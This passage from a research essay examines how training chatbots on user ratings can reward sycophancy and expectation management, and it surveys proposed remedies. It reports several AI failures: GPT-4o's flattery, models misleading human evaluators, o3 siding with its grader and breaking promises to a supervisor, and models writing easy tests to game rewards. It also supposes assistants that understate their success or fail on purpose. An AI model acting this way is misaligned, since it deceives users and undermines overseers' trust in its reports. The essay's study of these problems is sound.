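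This kind of training also gave the chatbot little incentive to prepare users for later disappointment, because the reward depended on the predicted heart for a single response. If a modest opening made users happier with the fifth answer, the reward for the opening would not reflect that. When Walker trained ELVIS, by contrast, the reward for the first line depended on the whole call.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

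OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes part of the problem to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

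This case involved real users of a widely used product, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the thumbs alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI reports no comparison between versions trained with and without the thumbs. Meta's experiment is better evidence that training on user approval changes a system's behaviour, because its three versions differed only in the weight given to hearts.

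The update also passed a small user test before its release. The users seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it based on the users' reactions and had no specific test for sycophancy. A version that had learned to lower users' expectations could pass in the same way, because the higher ratings would look like an improvement.

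Flattery can raise a rating directly, by making the user feel good. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests the update changed what users expected of ChatGPT.

### Convincing people and sounding certain

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) also reports that models trained with an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong. In the same study, models trained only on whether answers were correct or programs passed their tests showed fewer such side effects. On the question-answering task, people generally found these models' explanations unconvincing and often said they were unsure.

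So the reward caused the persuasion, not reinforcement learning in general. This is stronger evidence that training can exploit the weaknesses of human judges than a simulation would provide. But the evaluators misjudged the answer in front of them, so the training raised perceived performance without having to change any prior expectation.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models trained on human preferences used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while base models and models trained only to follow instructions did the opposite. In the same study, a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with added expressions of doubt −1.86. Human annotators were also biased against doubt, but showed no preference for added certainty.

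These results suggest that training on annotators' judgements would raise expectations, if it affects them at all. But an annotator who penalises "I think" in an answer might still appreciate a warning at the start of a long conversation, and doubt about one answer is different from modesty about a system's general abilities.

### Do models learn to side with their grader?

A policy could learn all of these tactics by trial and error, without representing the person or program that scores it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied whether training also makes a model act on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves like one that follows its users as long as the grader and the users prefer the same thing.

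The researchers therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented memos, news articles and other documents, according to which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy read documents with the preferences swapped. For a coding style f, the gap between the copies is

gap = rate of f (grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − rate of f (users prefer f, grader prefers the alternative)

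A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds, a scale that keeps differences comparable when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

The gap in the grader's favour grew during one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, whether the grader was compared with users or with OpenAI's leadership. The gap was measured at four stages, in versions without safety training, and averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. The gap between users and leadership changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everybody's preferences.

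In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, a late version broke its promise 87% of the time. When the preferences were swapped, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any documents, so the documents about finishing the task did not make it dishonest. The belief that honesty was rewarded made it keep its word. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a blog post on the same study, gives a simpler example. When a user asked for a random odd number but a stray note indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, a late version answered 4.

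If a reward-seeking model's training text included research on how expectations affect ratings, the model could apply that research directly instead of learning by trial and error that a modest opening can improve ratings. This is an inference from the study, which used automated graders of code and collected no satisfaction ratings.

Højmark and colleagues also treated users and the grader as separate parties with conflicting wishes. When users give the ratings, they are the grader, and the conflict is between what they rate highly and what serves them well, which the study did not test. The researchers warn that the trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Their method generally identified models deliberately trained to please either users or the grader, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four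 sets of tasks.

### Why learned modesty might have gone unnoticed

No study has directly shown that training produces expectation management, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because few experiments could have revealed it. ELVIS, for example, chose between two openings. One was "Hi, ELVIS here. I've got your mail," and the other told callers how many new messages they had and listed some commands. Training favoured the second, which probably gave callers a more realistic idea of what the system could do.

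This learned opening may have changed what real users expected, but it also improved the service. As Walker explains, a menu guides callers towards phrases that the system is more likely to understand. Because the reward came from the PARADISE formula, an opening that merely lowered expectations would have raised the reward only if it changed one of the formula's measures, for instance by making callers more likely to think they had finished the task.

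Other researchers have excluded from training the conversations in which a system would be rewarded for managing users' expectations. *Continuously Learning Neural Dialogue Management* (2016) describes a policy trained on 200 conversations with crowdworkers. The researchers used only conversations in which the user's rating agreed with an automatic check of success. If low expectations led a user to call a failed conversation a success, that conversation would have been left out.

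Users' expectations may have affected which trained policy scored higher. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) compared two policies on Amazon's Alexa. The more cautious one had an average rating of 3.06, and the more risk-taking one 2.92. The developers suggested that users had come to expect more since an earlier test and were less tolerant of mistakes. They did not measure those expectations, and with about 800 ratings in total, the difference could be chance. In their explanation, expectations affected the ratings, but neither policy had learned to change those expectations.

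Simulated users could make an experiment much easier, because they rate every reply. Meta's users gave a heart to only about one response in a thousand. At that rate, a researcher would need over 1.6 million responses from each of two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase in hearts. But simulated users' reactions to expectations depend entirely on their instructions and the underlying language model. If a policy learned to be modest with them, the cause might be a quirk of the simulation.

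Real users also bring expectations from advertisements and other chatbots, and they revise those expectations after the conversation. Williams and colleagues did not simulate what happened after the conversation, so their travellers never discovered that they had no ticket. Their main results also come from conversations of only one or two turns, because training on longer ones was unstable.

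## Can ratings be collected or used so that managing expectations does not pay?

Suppose a booking assistant tells travellers that it gets one booking in five wrong. If this is true, they can check their tickets before leaving home, or phone an agent about a complicated trip. If it gets only one in fifty wrong, the warning wastes their time and makes an ordinary success look impressive. The warning may raise ratings in either case, so developers can't tell from the ratings whether it is honest. A good remedy would stop rewarding false warnings without discouraging accurate ones.

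### Comparing what a system says with what it does

A developer can tell accurate warnings from inaccurate ones by comparing the system's stated success rates with its actual ones. A well-calibrated system, for example, succeeds in about 80% of the conversations where it states an 80% chance of success. This comparison doesn't show why training favoured the warnings, but it does show whether users can rely on them.

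Averages can hide manipulation. An assistant that succeeds 80% of the time with everyone could tell new users 60% and regular users 100%, and its average claim would be exactly right. A scoring rule avoids this problem by marking every claim separately. A common one, based on the Brier score, is

Score = 1 − (s − Y)²

where s is the stated probability of success and Y is 1 if the system succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true probability is p, the average score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (s − p)², which is highest when s equals p. Telling everyone 80% earns 0.84 on average, while telling half of them 60% and the other half 100% earns 0.80.

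Many modest openings, such as "I'm still learning", don't say how often the system succeeds. A developer could ask people who have read one how often they think the system succeeds, but this measures their beliefs, which may differ from what the system said. People who had seen Kocielnik and colleagues' accuracy dial still overestimated the email assistant, so an assistant scored on its users' beliefs would have had to understate its accuracy to score well. Scoring the literal claim, where there is one, avoids rewarding understatement.

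Language models' predictions of their own success are mostly too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked a second copy of each model how likely the finished work was to be correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's predicted success rate was 73% and its actual rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found every tested model overconfident, although most models' predictions distinguished successes from failures better than chance.

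Models can also underestimate their chances of success. When Kaddour and colleagues asked about attempts that were three quarters finished, Claude's average estimate fell to 17%, below its true success rate. Its estimates fell about as much for successful attempts as for failed ones, so the drop would have been little help to anyone deciding whether to rely on it.

These researchers asked for estimates directly. A model might give a researcher an accurate estimate but give users a lower one at the start of a conversation, so a developer should score the message that users see.

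### Training a system to describe itself accurately

Scoring rules can also serve as rewards. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to answer questions and state its confidence. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the model's probability p of being right. It is then p², so being right more often also raises the reward.

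The reward for correctness is essential because, with the scoring rule alone, a system that always fails and says so would get a perfect score. Damani and colleagues also show that the scoring rule has to be bounded, because under the logarithmic rule, another common choice, an answer that is certainly wrong can be rewarded more than one with an even chance of being right.

On questions that require combining several facts, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with the method, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only to be correct. Accuracy was about the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21 against 0.46.

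*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) extended the idea to tasks with many steps, which are closer to booking a trip. At each step of a simulated household task, the model estimated its probability of eventually succeeding. Training cut the calibration error of these estimates from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing task success. At the first step, when a warning would be most useful, the estimates already identified which tasks the model was likely to fail. They were much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

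Neither study rewarded its model with users' ratings, which could pull against accuracy. Suppose an assistant succeeds 80% of the time, and each ten points by which it understates this raises its rating by 0.1. That is between the weak and strong effects estimated earlier from the metaphor experiments. If the reward is the rating plus the score, its average changes as follows:

| Stated success rate | Score for accuracy | Change in rating | Total |
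|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| 80% (true) | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.75 | +0.30 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 0.59 | +0.50 | 1.09 |
| 10% | 0.35 | +0.70 | 1.05 |

The assistant gets the highest total score by claiming 30%. The penalty grows with the square of the understatement, while the gain in rating is proportional to it, so a small understatement raises the rating more than it adds to the penalty. If g is the gain in rating per unit of understated probability (here 1) and w is the weight on the scoring rule, the best understatement for the assistant is g/(2w), which shrinks as w grows but never reaches zero.

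A weight of 10 would reduce it to five percentage points but create a worse problem. Accurate prediction would count for so much that a certain failure would score higher than a probable success. If a success is worth two rating points, the assistant would score higher by failing on purpose, and predicting the failure, on any request it had less than about a 90% chance of fulfilling.

The developer could avoid this conflict by training a separate model only to predict success and having it write the claim. Ratings would then train only the policy. Damani and colleagues tested a separate predictor as a comparison, and it did nearly as well as their own method, with a gap of 0.07 on the original questions and 0.24 on the others. This approach requires running a second large model, and the policy could still add its own apologies around an accurate figure.

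### Asking users what they expected

Another approach is to measure expectations and correct the rating for them. *SUXES* (Turunen, Hakulinen and colleagues, 2009) describes a way of collecting expectations, developed for speech systems. Participants see an introduction to the system, then read nine statements such as "Speech input is quick to use". For each statement, they mark the lowest level they would accept and the highest level they would want on a seven-step scale. After using the system, they mark the level they experienced.

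The results are two differences, experienced minus acceptable and experienced minus desired. If a user would accept a 3, wants a 6 and experiences a 5, the experience is two points above the acceptable level and one below the desired level. Turunen and colleagues used the method with 38 people who tried a route planner and 26 who tried a phone-controlled media centre. In the media centre, speech exceeded the desired level for future use, while gestures fell below the acceptable level. A developer could conclude that the gestures needed work.

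These levels are what people would tolerate or like, so they are not quite expectations in the sense used so far. A traveller can want perfect speech recognition without believing they will get it.

Neither difference would make a good reward if the policy could influence users' answers. With Khadpe and colleagues' low-competence metaphors, ratings were 0.44 points higher and expectations 0.69 points lower, so a reward equal to the rating minus the expectation would rise by 1.13 points. The correction would therefore more than double the gain in reward from describing the system modestly.

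The developer should instead subtract only the expectation's effect on the rating. With the estimated slope of −0.64, this means adding 0.64 points to the reward for each point of expectation, which cancels the gain from the modest metaphors. But the estimate is very uncertain. If the true slope were −0.1, the corrected reward would rise by 0.54 points for each point of added expectation, and the policy would learn to raise users' expectations.

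If users report their expectations before the policy says anything, the policy cannot influence their answers in that conversation. But those answers are then the same whichever opening follows, so subtracting them from the ratings leaves the modest opening's 0.44-point advantage intact. Subtraction can still make comparisons more precise by accounting for differences between users. With returning users, it would create a new problem, because a disappointing conversation today would lower the expectation subtracted from tomorrow's rating.

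### Taking the opening out of the policy's control

The developer can write the opening and have the policy generate only the later messages. Training then can't change the opening, although the policy can still put an apology in the second message. The developer may also be tempted to test several openings and keep the one with the highest ratings, which would select for expectation management even though the policy doesn't write the opening.

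Assigning openings at random avoids that temptation and shows how much each one changes ratings. A developer could use these differences to estimate the slope needed for a correction. But a fixed or random opening can't warn users about the particular request they are about to make, while a separate predictor of success could.

A less restrictive method lets the policy write the opening but gives the opening no credit for the final rating. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train each step only on its own immediate reward, which can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. Ordinary training, such as that used for ELVIS, also rewards the opening for the final rating.

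One of their experiments resembles expectation management because a language model sets the standard for its own work. The model first wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, whether or not they were thorough, and for writing a program that passed them. Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests, and its programs then did badly on a separate, more demanding set. When the reward for the program no longer affected how the model learned to write tests, its programs scored lower on its own tests but did better on the demanding ones.

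For a dialogue system, reviewers would judge whether an opening was accurate and useful without knowing what ratings followed. Withholding the ratings matters because, in another experiment by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, the manipulation returned when approval of a first step was based on how well a fixed copy of the model then completed the task.

The method has no effect on tricks that raise ratings within a single step, such as a reply that apologises and answers at once and is then rated. It also depends on reviewers recognising a good opening. They might have missed the value of ELVIS's list of commands, which was found by training on the results of whole calls. And if reviewers dislike expressions of doubt, as annotators have in other studies, they may approve of overconfident openings.

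### Having somebody else judge

Outside raters could read the conversation without seeing the messages that set expectations. *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2013) provides evidence on whether such raters can replace users. It analyses 128 calls in which 38 people asked an automated line about buses in Pittsburgh and rated their satisfaction after each exchange. Advanced students of computer science and engineering, whom the paper calls experts, listened to the recordings and rated the same exchanges.

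Ultes and colleagues recommend collecting ratings from experts rather than users because experts are cheaper and don't interrupt the caller. The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 and moderate agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.5). These figures may somewhat overstate the similarity, because both kinds of rating started at 5 in every call and any tendency to fall as problems accumulated would make them agree more. Averaged across the rating levels, models trained on expert ratings correctly predicted about 34% of users' ratings, compared with 20% by chance and 50% for the best model trained on users' own ratings.

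The experts in this study heard the openings too, so the study does not show that outside raters are immune to expectation management. Hiding the opening from raters would prevent it from influencing them directly, but they would still see its effect on the user, who might ask only easy questions after a modest introduction. They also could not give credit for an honest warning. Raters have their own expectations as well, which instructions can change.

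*Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) compared ratings from students who had talked with four chatbots to ratings from outside students, crowdworkers and chatbot developers. The two groups of students agreed little about the quality of individual conversations (0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When they used scores, all groups except the developers found fairly similar differences between the chatbots. Outside raters therefore seem better suited to comparing systems than to judging how well one conversation served its user, although only eight outside students and three developers took part.

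Pairwise comparison can hold the user's expectation constant. If a user reads one opening and then chooses between two replies, any effect of the opening applies to both. Training on such votes gives the policy no reason to change the opening, but the replies themselves can still contain apologies. If users compare two whole conversations with different openings, the expectation effect can return, along with the carry-over that counterbalancing does not remove. Finch and colleagues also found that pairwise choices depended more on the judge than scores did.

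### Checking the outcome

A developer can check the airline's records and reward completed bookings directly. Changing how users feel about their bookings then brings no gain, because the way a system opens a conversation cannot change whether a ticket exists. But this measure leaves out much of what users care about, and it would not have distinguished between the versions of ELVIS.

The developer must also decide what counts as an attempt. Williams and colleagues trained an assistant that learned to talk users out of trips it could not book, which raises the success rate if only attempted bookings count. Recording what users want before the conversation, and counting abandoned requests as failures, removes that advantage, but it also penalises an honest assistant for telling someone that a trip is a bad idea.

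Users can also rate the system after they learn the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) tested this with 200 people who used shopping chatbots to find products that met a requirement, such as a television with a particular resolution. The researchers had trained one chatbot on simulated users' immediate ratings, and the other on ratings the simulated users gave after learning whether the product was suitable.

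| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit from the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted it | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' immediate ratings were indistinguishable, although one chatbot often misled its users. This is strong evidence for delaying ratings when a system might hide failures or oversell a product.

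Delaying the rating would do less to discourage underselling. If the assistant promises a refund in ten days and it arrives in three, a user who rates the assistant on the third day has just been pleasantly surprised, so the later rating could reward the false estimate more than an immediate rating would. Liang and colleagues did not test this, because their chatbots described products, not their own performance.

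### Giving no credit for changed expectations

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose training a system on only some of the effects of its actions. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to manipulate it harmfully. The system gets no credit for reward it gains by changing a delicate part.

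They illustrate this with an agent trained to reach an ice cream before it melts, while a person blocks the short path beside a river. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push the person into the water. Under the proposed objective, training evaluates each action as if the person had stayed on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to the person's position even though it has no incentive to change it.

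In a dialogue system, the delicate part would be the user's expectation. An opening affects the rating through both service quality and expectation. Training would reward the opening according to the rating the user would have given if their expectation had been the same as after some default opening. This removes the expectation term c·ΔE, so the change in reward is a·ΔQ instead of a·ΔQ + c·ΔE.

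An apology might delay every answer, lowering the quality of service by 0.2 points, but raise ratings by 0.44 points by lowering expectations. With a = 0.6, its ordinary reward is −0.12 + 0.44 = +0.32, so training on that reward favours the apology, while training on the path-specific reward of −0.12 removes it. A reminder to have travel dates ready, which improves the service by 0.3 points and doesn't change expectations, has a reward of +0.18 under both.

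To calculate this reward, the developer has to predict how users would have rated the conversation if their expectations had been different. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that experiments alone generally can't determine such effects over several steps, so the developer has to add assumptions or use a simulation. If a flattering description makes a conversation more enjoyable, the developer must also decide whether that enjoyment counts as part of the service.

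The default also needs a definition. The paper suggests simulating a trusted policy, writing a rule for how the delicate part normally develops, or freezing that part at its starting value. It tests all three in a simulated article recommender, where the delicate part is readers' interests. Each reduced the drift in those interests without noticeably hurting the recommendations, but none stopped it, because the simulated readers grew more interested in whatever they saw, even when the articles were random. Similarly, a chatbot that had learned to apologise from its training text might keep apologising without being rewarded for it.

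A path-specific reward also does not reward honest warnings, since a warning helps by changing what the user believes, so it would need to be combined with a scoring rule for accuracy. Once understatement no longer raises the reward, even a small weight on accuracy makes the truth the claim that earns the highest reward, so the developer avoids creating an incentive to fail on purpose. But the correction has to be fairly precise. In the earlier example, if it removed only four fifths of the gain from understatement, an assistant with a weight of 1 on accuracy would still understate its success rate by ten percentage points.

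### Whose standard should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the more general problem of a system that can change how people evaluate it in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the reward depends on a person's state of mind, including beliefs, preferences and emotions, which the system's actions can alter. The designer must then choose which state of mind to use when evaluating the system.

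If the metaphors in Khadpe and colleagues' experiment changed only the standard by which people judged the bot, the ratings fit this pattern:

| Standard used for the rating | After a confident opening | After a modest opening |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expectation | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Lowered expectation | 4.02 | 4.02 |

The openings are equally good under either standard. The gain of 0.44 appears only because users giving ordinary satisfaction ratings judge each opening by a different standard, so the top left figure is compared with the bottom right one. Using the same standard for both openings when calculating the reward removes the gain, but the choice of standard still matters if the openings also change the service.

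Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. An objective that uses the standard people hold at the end, as a survey does, leaves a system especially free to change that standard. Using their initial standard removes the direct incentive to change it, but a traveller who believed an exaggerated advertisement would then keep judging the assistant by that advertisement, whatever they had learned since.

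A third option is the standard that people would have developed without the system's influence. It is unclear what that standard would be for a chatbot, because even a blank screen creates some expectation. A stricter version, in which the system may not change expectations at all, would rule out honest warnings.

The most cautious objective accepts a behaviour only if the person would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing, by every standard they might use. It then excludes any behaviour that could be improved by one standard without becoming worse by another. An apology that delays the service would fail this second test, because the same service without the delay is better by every standard. A useful warning could pass. But where standards conflict, doing nothing may be the only acceptable behaviour.

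Carroll and colleagues also show that changing how far into the future training counts rewards is not a general solution. A shorter horizon can remove the gain from preparing users for a later rating, as in Farquhar, Varma and colleagues' method, but it can also hide the later harm from a trick. Misleading headlines, for example, win clicks at first but eventually lose readers' trust.

The remaining possibility is to choose one standard as correct. This is controversial for political opinions but easier for expectations about performance, which can be checked against the facts. The natural choice is the standard of a user who knows how often the system succeeds. That standard doesn't determine how much failure a user should tolerate, which is closer to what Turunen and colleagues' "acceptable" level measures.

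A developer could approximate this standard by showing a random sample of users an accurate success rate before they begin, without an opening message from the policy. A reward model trained only on these users' ratings could then score other conversations with their expectation-setting messages removed. Some users would not believe the figure, as happened with Kocielnik and colleagues' dial, and the reward model might still give higher scores for apologies later in the conversation. There seems to be no published test of this method, or of path-specific objectives, that uses users' satisfaction ratings as the reward.
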